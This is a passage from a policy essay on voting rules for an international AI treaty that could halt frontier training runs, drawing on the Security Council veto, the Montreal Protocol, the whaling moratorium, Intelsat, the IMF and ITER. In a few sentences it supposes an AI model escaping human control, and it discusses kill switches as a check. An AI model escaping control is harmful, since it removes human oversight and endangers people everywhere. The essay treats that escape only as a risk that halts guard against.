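The panel of experts on North Korea ended in a similar way. Since 2009 it had reported on violations of UN sanctions, and by 2024 it was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying arms to Russia for the war in Ukraine. Russia vetoed its renewal on 28 March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April.

| Date of veto | What the draft would have extended | For | Against | Abstaining |
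|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Syria investigation, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Syria investigation, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November 2017 | Syria investigation, 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 28 March 2024 | North Korea panel, one year | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Much of this is explained by what happens when the Council fails to act. Both bodies had temporary mandates, so one permanent member could close them by vetoing their renewal. The sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date and stayed in force, because lifting them would have taken a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used the same feature of the Council's rules for its "snapback" of sanctions. An AI treaty that relied on the Council for expert findings would do better to give the experts a permanent mandate. Otherwise a permanent member could respond to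 an unwelcome test result by vetoing the renewal of the institute that produced it.

### Attempts to limit the veto

The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, decided in April 2022 to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. A government that blocked a halt would then have to defend itself in public, and the test results might become widely known. But the Assembly cannot reverse the veto. It debated the closure of the North Korea panel in April 2024, and the panel closed anyway. There is also no obvious sign that the rule has restrained governments from using the veto. In June and September 2025, the United States vetoed drafts that demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, though the other fourteen Council members supported them. The rule may have prevented some vetoes, but this would be hard to detect because a threatened veto often keeps a draft from reaching a vote.

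In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A code of conduct launched the same year asks all Council members not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 countries have endorsed the code, including France and Britain, but neither has cast a veto since 1989. The United States, Russia and China had not endorsed it by its tenth anniversary in 2025. A similar pledge about AI would change little unless the United States and China signed it, and each could still say that the evidence for a particular halt was not credible.

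Compulsory abstention would be stronger. Parties to a dispute already have a duty to abstain, which governments seldom invoke, and Australia and Ukraine called in October 2014 for the Council to apply it. The duty does not cover decisions under Chapter VII, which would include a halt order, so drafters would have to extend it and define who is a party. If only the country hosting the training run had to abstain, its main rival could still vote. An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, so any of those five could block the change.

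Members of an AI treaty could instead promise one another not to use their vetoes on matters the treaty covers. The United States made a similar argument in 1946, saying that states would accept the exception freely and that the Charter would not change. A government that broke the promise would violate the treaty, but its vote in the Council would probably still count. Drafters also could not avoid the veto just by labelling a halt determination procedural. The great powers declared in 1945 that a permanent member could also veto the preliminary decision on whether a question is procedural, a manoeuvre diplomats call the "double veto".

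Governments have had more success bypassing the Council. After the North Korea panel closed, eleven countries set up their own monitoring team, which publishes reports but has no UN mandate. In June 2018, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against the decision but had no veto there.

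## Qualified and double majorities

Russia lost the 2018 vote on chemical attacks because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can act without unanimity. If its members do not reach consensus within 24 hours, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to decide whether to halt training.

### The case for outvoting a member

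A government has strong reasons to protect its own AI developers, which may bring it tax revenue, military advantages and prestige. On a council of 15 with a two-thirds rule, it could keep a dangerous training run going only if five other governments voted with it, and most of them would gain little from the run.

Countries that do not build frontier AI would also have a say. If an AI system escaped human control, people in Kenya or Chile might be in as much danger as people in California, yet MIRI's council of two gives their governments no vote.

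A majority rule also works much better than consensus in a large council. For the fifteen members in the earlier calculation, a two-thirds rule would raise the chance of passing a justified halt from 21% under consensus to 99.8%. A three-quarters rule, which needs twelve votes, would still give a 94% chance. Bloc voting would reduce the real gain.

The drawback is that a majority can exploit a minority. Forethought summarises work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who argue that requiring a higher share of votes makes it harder to decide anything but means fewer states can be outvoted. About 45% of post-war international organisations used majority voting and 35% used unanimity, with security organisations more likely to require unanimity. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an exception, as its board takes most decisions by simple majority.

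### AI proposals that use majority voting

The most explicit proposal comes from Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a report for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The IAIGO would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised development of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. In its General Assembly, "critical decisions require a two-thirds majority of total weighted votes". Its Executive Council, which would enforce the rules, uses "qualified majorities rather than vetoes".

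The Council could order the immediate shutdown of a high-risk system or restrict access to computing power worldwide. In an emergency it could act with two thirds of its "available" members, subject to review by the full Council within seven days. This is the closest the proposal comes to a voting rule for halts. Christoph calls it a departure from "the usual consensus requirement", although the earlier passage rules out vetoes. Another sentence in the same section requires approval from the Council's chair and two deputy chairs, with a full review within 48 hours. The appendix headed "Model Treaty Text" only summarises what a treaty would contain, so it does not settle which procedure applies.

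The word "available" also needs a definition. If eight of twenty members could not join a call at short notice, eight of the remaining twelve, or 40% of the whole Council, could shut down a system. A government that expected to lose might argue afterwards that its representative had no proper chance to vote.

Christoph limits any member or coalition in the Assembly to 40% of the votes so that no bloc can dominate. The cap would stop a bloc from passing decisions by itself but not from blocking them, since more than one third of the votes is enough to defeat a two-thirds vote.

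Majority rules are otherwise rare in AI treaty drafts. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have its members meet at least once a year to review the computation limits, which a future agency would adjust, but it does not specify how the members or the agency would vote. MIRI's earlier draft had a majority rule, which MIRI later replaced with consensus.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows a majority of its members to tighten its rules. They can make "adjustments", such as deeper or faster cuts in the production of chemicals already on its lists. UNEP's *Article 2*, the original text published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to exhaust all efforts at consensus first. "As a last resort", two thirds of the members present and voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least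 half of all members' consumption of the chemicals. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it.

The consumption test favoured rich countries, which used most of the chemicals. In 1990 the members replaced it with a double majority, as UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) sets out. An adjustment now needs two thirds of all votes, a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply, and a majority of the other members.

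If 60 developing countries and 40 others vote, for example, an adjustment needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. All 60 developing countries plus ten others would meet the overall threshold but fall short of the 21 votes needed from the others. All 40 of the others plus 27 developing countries would also meet it but fall short of the 31 needed from developing countries. Either group can therefore block an adjustment that the other supports, but no single country can.

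The Montreal Protocol's members have usually agreed on adjustments without a vote. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists several rounds, including those of 1992, 1995 and 1997. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. But if nobody has forced a major power to accept an adjustment, we cannot tell from the record whether one would have obeyed.

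The treaty also gives members reasons to stay. Developing countries that use little of the chemicals received ten more years to comply, and a Multilateral Fund covers their agreed extra costs. If the money or technology falls short, a developing country can notify the other members, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. Members must also ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, and a member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical.

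Adjustments can only change limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical generally requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A halt determination would resemble an adjustment, because states would have accepted the duty to halt when they joined, and the vote would decide only when that duty applied.

Under the Montreal Protocol, members must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting, and it normally takes effect six months after the official notice of the decision. The American training run in the earlier example took only 19 days, so an AI council would need to vote within days and have its decision take effect at once. That would leave little time for the bargaining that has made votes unnecessary under the Protocol.

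### The 1982 vote to stop commercial whaling

The moratorium on commercial whaling is a closer precedent, because an international body voted to stop an industry while several of its members still profited from it. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 convention, and changing them takes three quarters of the votes cast for and against. In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium. Similar proposals in the commission failed in 1972, 1973 and 1974, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. They failed because eight to ten of the commission's roughly 20 members at the time followed Japan's lead, according to a staff report in the US House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). If all 20 voted, six votes against were enough to block a change.

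Opponents of whaling won by changing who could vote. Eighteen countries joined the International Whaling Commission between 1980 and 1982, most of them sympathetic to conservation. The winning proposal came from the Seychelles and set catch limits of zero for all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The Seychelles had first attended as a member in 1979, according to *Thirty-First Annual Meeting of the International Whaling Commission, 1979*.

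On 23 July 1982 the commission adopted it by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. The majority was 78% of the votes cast. If the rule had counted abstentions, the share would have been 68% and the proposal would have failed. It would also have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

Both sides knew how much depended on which countries were members. During the meeting, a consultant to the Japan Whaling Association cabled St Lucia to question whether its delegates represented it. The commission suspended its session until the country's prime minister, who was in Washington, confirmed that they did. St Lucia voted for the ban.

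The majority also made concessions to win. Some governments that disliked whaling feared that the whaling states would leave, and Switzerland abstained partly for this reason. To reassure these governments, supporters of the ban delayed it for three years and allowed higher catches in the meantime. The final limits for 1983 were about 6,000 whales higher than a committee had recommended earlier in the week, and only about 2,000 below the existing total of about 14,000. The supporters received no promise in return that the whaling states would accept the ban. A council deciding on a dangerous training run could hardly offer a three-year delay, so it would need some other concession, such as compensation.

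The whaling states also had a serious argument about evidence. The convention requires decisions to be based on scientific findings, and the commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a complete ban. Japan pointed out that there were hundreds of thousands of minke whales. Supporters of the ban replied that the data were poor, partly because whaling states had supplied incomplete figures, and that poor data were a reason for caution. An AI council could easily face the same argument if governments voted for a halt after its technical experts had found the evidence inconclusive.

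### What the outvoted states did

The convention allows a government to exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. The other three countries that had voted against it did not object, so it bound them.

| Voted against | Objected? | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Stopped commercial whaling |
| South Korea | No | Stopped commercial whaling |
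| Iceland | No | Hunted for "scientific" purposes from 1986, left, rejoined in 2002 and resumed commercial whaling in 2006 |
| Peru | Yes, until 1983 | Stopped commercial whaling |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Stopped commercial whaling in 1987; Russia keeps the objection |
| Japan | Yes, until 1987–88 | Hunted under scientific permits, then left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling |
| Norway | Yes | Resumed commercial whaling in 1993 |

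Some of these decisions followed bargaining. Peru withdrew its objection in return for keeping a slightly reduced quota for 1984, according to Dekker's *Whaling nations break ranks as end in sight*. Japan gave way under pressure from the United States. Under American law, a country that undermined the whaling rules would lose at least half of its fishing allocation in US waters, and the president could ban imports of its fish. In 1984 Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to impose the penalties. *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* shows that Japan withdrew its objection in three steps between May 1987 and April 1988.

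Japan then used an exception for scientific research to keep hunting, until the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014. In 1989 the commission criticised Japan, Norway and Iceland for planning to kill whales under this exception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*. Governments could abuse an exemption for safety research in an AI treaty in the same way if each decided for itself what counted as research.

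Iceland got around the ban another way, by leaving the commission in 1992 and rejoining ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. Mexico responded that it would not regard Iceland as a member, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Iceland remained a member, and its whalers resumed hunting. A treaty that allowed reservations would give an outvoted state an obvious reason to leave and rejoin with one.

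The ban still had a large effect. Ian Hurd's *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) gives catches of about 66,000 whales in 1961, 386 in 1989 and 2,000 in 2008. Much of the fall came before the ban, so the 1982 commercial limit of 14,000 is a fairer starting point. The Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling, reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed 38,539 whales between the start of the ban and 2018 (AWI 2018), fewer than three years at the 1982 limit would have allowed. But whaling was already in decline, and some of the countries that stopped might have done so without a vote.

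The required majority has since made the ban almost impossible to lift. The proposal set a separate limit of zero for each whale stock, so whaling countries would need three quarters of the votes to change any of them. They responded by recruiting members of their own. In 2006 The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* predicted that 37 members would vote with Japan and 30 against. That June, the whaling side won a declaration by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The ban stayed in force because the vote fell far short of three quarters.

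A compromise might have reduced the catch from about 2,000 whales to fewer than 1,000 in return for legalizing some commercial whaling again. It collapsed in 2010 after campaigners on both sides opposed it. *Almost Saving Whales* argues that opponents of whaling cared more about keeping the legal limit at zero than about how many whales died. Japan proposed a limited return to commercial whaling in 2018, lost by 41 votes to 27, and left the following year. The majority kept the zero limit but lost a member that had stayed for 37 years after the original vote. An AI treaty could reduce the risk of losing members by making a halt easier to lift than to impose, or by having it expire unless members renewed it.

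### The EU's double threshold on an AI council

The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote on EU laws, protects minorities in a different way. A proposal normally needs the support of 55% of member states, which is 15 of the current 27, and these must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. States representing more than 35% of the population can therefore block it, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population but still need a fourth country to block a law. Any 13 states can also block one, however small, because only 14 would remain and 15 are needed to pass it.

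Forethought notes that the EU still requires unanimity, rather than this rule, for decisions on tax and security. Even governments that have made laws together for decades are unwilling to be outvoted on security, and the United States and China would probably see a halt to frontier AI training as a security matter.

Suppose an AI council used the EU's thresholds and had twelve members: the United States, China, India, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and Nigeria. A halt would need seven votes. The drafters could choose either population, as in the EU, or computing capacity as the second measure. In this example, the United States has 60% of the members' computing capacity, China has 20% and the others have 2% each.

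| Members voting against the halt | Population as second measure | Computing capacity as second measure |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Halt | Halt |
| United States and China | Halt | Halt |
| United States, Britain, Japan and Canada | Halt | Training continues |
| China, Brazil, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates | Training continues | Halt |
| Any six members | Training continues | Training continues |

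A population measure would favour China, which has about 34% of the people in these twelve countries and could block a halt with any three allies. The United States has about 8% and would need five allies unless India or China joined it. Under the computing measure, the United States would need three allies, while China would need five unless the United States joined it. Neither government is likely to accept the measure that favours the other.

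The second row of the table is more worrying because the United States and China could both oppose a halt and still be outvoted, since blocking one takes at least four states. Ten countries with 20% of the computing capacity could order a halt in the two countries with the other 80%. This would give strong influence to states that bear the risk, but it is hard to imagine either power carrying out the order.

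The Montreal Protocol's separate groups might work better. If the United States, China, Britain and France formed one group as hosts of leading developers, and the other eight members formed another, a halt would need majorities of three in the first group and five in the second. Neither the United States nor China could block a halt alone to protect its own companies, but the two together could. If they were the only members of the first group, each would again have a veto, because a majority would require both.

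### If an outvoted power refuses

States that lose a vote do not always ignore it or leave, so the usual objection that powerful states will do so is too strong as a general claim. Japan, backed by the Soviet Union, warned in July 1982 that a ban would break up the whaling commission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982). The commission survived, and four of the seven countries that had voted against the ban gave up commercial whaling.

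The United States would be harder to pressure into accepting a halt to AI training than Japan was over whaling. Whaling was a small part of Japan's economy, and the United States could threaten Japan's fishing industry, which was worth more. If a council voted to halt training in the United States, no larger country could put similar pressure on Washington. China and the EU could restrict trade, but the United States could retaliate, and it might consider a lead in AI worth the lost trade. The ozone treaty's trade rules are a useful model for smaller countries, which depend on imported chips, but they would be less effective against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

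Drafters could copy the whaling convention and let an outvoted state exempt itself by objecting. This might persuade more states to join and keep them talking after a lost vote. But exemptions would be riskier for AI than for whaling, because a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, while one country's whalers could not undo the recovery of every whale stock. If the country hosting the training run could exempt itself, it would in effect have a veto over halts on its own territory, which majority voting is supposed to remove.

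Without a right to object, the most important states might never join. At the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, many decisions of the 36-member council require two thirds of the votes and a majority in each of several groups of states. These rules protect minorities even more than the Montreal Protocol does. The United States has still not joined the Authority, and Forethought tentatively attributes this to the other countries' refusal to give it more votes than everyone else.

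## Weighted voting

A country that refuses to join with an equal vote may join if it gets more votes. According to Forethought, about a fifth of the international organisations created after the Second World War weighted their votes. These were typically development banks and bodies that manage trade in a commodity.

The argument for doing the same in an AI treaty is that the countries with the most at stake should have the most say. The United States and China would lose far more from a halt than Chile would, and they would have to carry it out. Weighted votes can reflect smaller differences in stake than vetoes can. A council could give Japan or India a few per cent of the votes without letting either block any decision it opposed, which MIRI's consensus rule would allow. The weights can also change as countries gain or lose power, unlike the Security Council's permanent seats.

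But a single member or bloc with a large enough share of the votes, such as the 40% that Christoph would allow, can block a decision without a formal veto.

### Intelsat's early rules

Forethought, a research nonprofit, favours Intelsat as the precedent for AI. Intelsat was set up in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1%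 each.

Intelsat's governing committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast could settle most matters, so the United States, with 61 votes, could decide them alone. Fourteen important matters, including budgets and satellite launches, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5. The United States needed allies to reach that total, and the other members could not reach it without the United States because they had only 39 votes between them.

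The requirement for 12.5 extra votes gave the Europeans some influence. They had 30.5 votes, and if they all refused, the United States could get at most 8.5 more, from Canada, Australia and Japan. After sixty days, however, the requirement on some of these matters fell to exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay a launch contract but not block it permanently.

The agreement also limited new members to a combined 17% of the votes, which kept the American share above half. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%. Most decisions under the early rules were unanimous, so there is little evidence of how the formula worked in a serious dispute.

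A threshold that falls over time is attractive for halts because a deadlock could not last indefinitely. Sixty days would be far too long for the 19-day training run in the earlier example, but drafters could choose two days instead. The larger problem is that Intelsat's formula made it easier for the strongest member to get something built. Suppose the twelve-member council from the previous section used it, with 60% of the votes for the United States, 20% for China and 2% for each of the others. A halt would need 72.5% of the votes. The United States could order one with the support of China or any seven other members, so it could stop training in China even if China objected. The other eleven members together could not order a halt anywhere, including in the United States, against its wishes.

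### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence. Governments would pool their money to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. The plan is to build AI rather than halt it, although one aim is to give the builders time to slow down or pause. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

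The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries' votes would depend on their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which must have stopped training frontier models. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes.

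Most decisions would take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' condition. If companies bought the whole 23% and only equity with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds. Under the draft treaty, it could then make the major decisions alone as well.

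Pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently order or refuse a pause by itself. Physical control is the stronger check, because half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one of them could use the switches alone, New Zealand could impose a halt that the other eight founders opposed. The proposal acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

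Forethought admits that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that the likely alternative is American control without any partners. This argument is reasonable for an alliance that wants to build AGI together, but weaker for a halt treaty, which would need China. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept Chinese membership, though China could join later. China would then need the project's approval to train any model above 10^27 FLOP, and a simple American majority could refuse it.

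The allies may also want more than 15%. In the 1960s the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they lacked the technology. Today the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its most advanced chips. Forethought accepts that this gives American allies more bargaining power and that they might hold out for a better deal.

### The IMF's 85% threshold

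The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, is the best-known organisation with weighted votes. Each of its 191 members contributes a quota that broadly reflects the size of its economy, and votes mostly follow quotas. Approving a loan takes half of the votes, but major policy decisions take 85%. The United States has 16.49% of the votes and can block these decisions alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) explains, but no other member can. Postponing a repayment takes 70% and selling gold takes 85%, according to the IMF (2016).

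The United States can use this veto by doing nothing. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to reform its board and increase quotas, but the board reform needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. The United States then held 16.75%, so the other members could reach only 83.25%. Most members had accepted the reform by April 2015, but Congress had not approved it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Congress approved it that December. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted by January 2016.

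Another quota increase, which members approved in 2023, still needed approval from Congress in April 2026, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). These cases involved new money or a change to the IMF's founding treaty, so a vote on a halt need not take as long. But an AI treaty should state that a government's representative can cast a binding vote at once. Otherwise, a halt could be delayed until a national legislature approves it.

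A treaty based on the IMF would also have to specify whether a halt is an ordinary decision or a major one. On the twelve-member council, an 85% threshold would give the United States and China each a veto without naming them, since both have more than 15% of the votes. A halt would need both of them and at least three of the other ten. This is close to MIRI's council of two, except that any eight of the smaller members could also block a halt.

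### Small shares for large countries at ITER

The United States, China and Russia have each accepted a small share of the votes in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Europe has 45.6% of the votes, in line with its contribution, while India, Japan, South Korea and those three countries have about 9.1% each. ITER is better evidence than Intelsat that rivals can share an organisation with weighted votes.

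However, ITER uses weighted votes only when consensus fails, and the budget, new members and the choice of director-general all require unanimity. Decisions related to Article 14, which covers safety and licensing, also need the host's consent, according to the voting clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. A similar clause in an AI treaty could let the country hosting a dangerous training run block a halt. ITER is also slower, as its council normally meets only twice a year (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006).

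### Which measure of stake to use

The IMF and ITER could base votes on money because contributing money was central to both. An AI body could weight votes by any of several plausible measures, which favour different countries. The table applies four of them to the same twelve-member council, with a two-thirds threshold. The budget row assumes that members pay in proportion to their contributions to the regular UN budget.

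| Measure | United States | China | Other ten | Who could block a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 60% | 20% | 20% | The United States alone |
| Population | 8% | 34% | 57% | China alone or India alone |
| Budget share | 31% | 28% | 41% | The United States or China, with one ally such as Britain |
| Equal votes | 8% | 8% | 83% | Any five members |

Weighting votes by computing capacity would give the most votes to the countries with the most to lose from a halt. This helps persuade them to join, but it also gives them the most influence over whether to stop their own companies. Countries would gain votes by building the data centres that the treaty is supposed to control. Drafters would have to decide whether an American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates adds to the American or the Emirati vote, and what to do about capacity that a government hides. The Netherlands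 would get few votes even though the world depends on its chipmaking machines.

Population is a better measure of how many people an AI catastrophe could harm. But weighting votes by population would give India more votes than any other member, even though it hosts few leading developers.

Weighting votes by budget contributions rewards countries that pay for the inspectors and laboratories, but the votes might be too cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is a few hundred million dollars a year, less than the cost of a single large AI data centre. If an AI body had a similar budget, a government could buy a large share of the votes for a small fraction of what its companies would lose in a halt. A fixed scale of contributions would prevent this, but governments would then argue about the scale.

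Giving every member an equal number of basic votes can reduce the advantage that any of these measures gives to the largest members. Basic votes make up about 5% of the total at the IMF. On the AI council, if the remaining votes were allocated by computing capacity, basic votes would have to make up more than half of the total before the United States lost its power to block a halt alone. The World Bank's insurance agency, MIGA, goes further than the IMF and adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

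Capping the largest member's share of the vote can also give another member a veto. If drafters limited the United States to 30% and divided the rest in proportion to computing capacity, China's share would rise to 35%, and China would gain the veto that the United States had lost. Drafters would need to cap both countries' shares to prevent this.

Whatever the measure, the weights will become outdated. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its share of IMF votes is still only about 6%. Frustration over this was probably one reason China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). A country with too few votes in an AI body could likewise set up a rival one. Computing capacity can shift within a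 few years, so an AI treaty would need to update its weights automatically, without requiring the consent of countries that would lose votes. Countries may still disagree about the formula for doing so. The IMF acknowledges that its members disagree about whether its 2008 formula still works.

### Why votes and power differ

A member with twice as many votes does not necessarily have twice as much influence. The Banzhaf index is a common measure of influence. It covers every combination of members that has enough votes to win, and a member is decisive in a combination if the others would lose without it. A member's score is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

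Suppose five members, A to E, have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 votes, and a halt needs 70. No combination can win without A, because the others have only 50 votes between them. A needs at least 20 more votes, which it can get in 11 ways, such as from B alone or from C and E. A is decisive in all 11 combinations, B in five, C in three, and D and E in one each. That makes 21 cases, so A's power is 11/21, or about 52%.

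| Member | Votes | Power if a halt needs 51 votes | Power if it needs 70 | Power if it needs 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 79% | 52% | 33% |
| B | 20 | 5% | 24% | 33% |
| C | 15 | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| D | 10 | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| E | 5 | 5% | 5% | 7% |

At a threshold of 70, only A has a veto. At 85, B also has one, because the other four members have only 80 votes. A and B then have equal power, although A has two and a half times as many votes. At 51, B has no more power with its 20 votes than E has with five, because A needs only one partner and any of the other members is enough.

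A higher threshold also makes it harder for A to pass a decision it wants. If A wants a halt and each of the others is equally likely to vote for or against, the halt passes 94% of the time at a threshold of 51, 69% at 70 and 31% at 85. Leech, in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, found a similar pattern in the IMF's 1999 votes. The United States' share of the power over ordinary decisions was considerably larger than its 17% share of the votes, but the 85% rule limited its power. Leech recommended simple majorities for all decisions and argued that the United States should support them if it wanted more influence.

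That advice suits a country that mainly wants the IMF to act. A country that mainly wants to protect its own AI companies would probably accept less power to impose halts in return for a secure veto.

Reducing a country's voting weight can increase its power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes earlier research on an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty that reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index. Drafters should therefore calculate each country's power as well as its votes before they agree on a formula.

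The index treats every combination of members as equally likely. In practice, governments vote with their allies, and the country hosting a training run will usually oppose stopping it. The index therefore cannot predict how a particular vote will go, but it is useful for comparing rules before anyone knows which runs will cause disputes.

### Objections from states with few votes

Weighted voting gives many countries almost no influence. Ethiopia is in the middle of a four-year IMF reform programme but has only 0.09% of the votes at the IMF (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). Vijay Prashad calculates from the IMF's voting shares that one person in the global North has as much voting power as nine in the South. The objection to such unequal votes would be stronger for an AI body, because Ethiopians would share the danger from models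 built elsewhere.

One reply is that poorer countries would gain nothing from a fairer treaty that the United States refused to join. This is convincing if weighted votes bring in a country that then accepts some real limits, but much less so if that country can block every halt on its own territory, since the treaty would then mainly restrict everyone else.

The IMF's record suggests that unfair weights can be hard to correct later. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* found that rich countries kept a large majority after a round of reforms, while the combined share of developing countries other than Brazil, Russia, India and China fell by three percentage points. The United States kept its veto. Intelsat is a more encouraging example, because its members had promised from the start to replace the first agreement, and the American share fell. An AI treaty could similarly give its first weights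 an expiry date.

Unfair weights could also make a halt less effective. The IMF (2026) says representative governance is fundamental to its credibility and legitimacy, and the Congressional Research Service notes that developing countries may be less willing to follow the IMF's advice if they think the West dominates it. An AI body would need such countries to report smuggled chips and refuse to host training moved abroad to escape a halt. Still, Forethought points out that some developing countries supported weighted voting in development banks while opposing it elsewhere. They might accept it in an AI body that also offered money or access to computing power.

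Drafters could require a double majority of members and weighted votes, much as the IMF does for amendments. But this would only help small states block decisions, and a country without frontier developers is more likely to want a halt than to oppose one. To help such a country get a halt, drafters would have to reduce or exclude the votes of the country hosting the run. On the twelve-member council weighted by computing capacity, excluding the United States would leave China with half of the remaining votes, and the United States would be very unlikely to agree to give its main rival that much say over American training.

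## Halts that stand unless a vote stops them

If the default were reversed, one state or a technical body could halt training, and it would resume only if those who wanted to continue won a vote.

### The case for making opponents find the votes

Halting first and voting afterwards makes sense where waiting for a vote is more dangerous than halting. A developer can usually restart a halted run, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model. In the example under MIRI's draft, leaving the 1,000 H100 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $670,000 if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Even with 100,000 chips, the cost would be about $67 million. If the council instead spent two weeks seeking votes, the run might finish, and nobody may be able to recall a model that has escaped human control.

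A reversed default also means that a government that stays away from the vote helps keep the halt in place, whereas its absence would help the developer if starting a halt required a share of all members' votes. South Korea, for example, relies on the United States for its defence and might never vote to stop an American company, but it might be willing to stay away when Washington needs votes to restart the training.

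The host government also has more reason to share its own institute's test results, since it has little incentive to publish them while training continues. A government that needs seven votes to restart a run will probably let foreign testers examine the model much sooner.

### How UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025

The best recent test of a reversed default comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators solved this with a procedure known as snapback. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting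 Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the procedure's two stages. A party that believed another was guilty of "significant non-performance" could take the matter to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.

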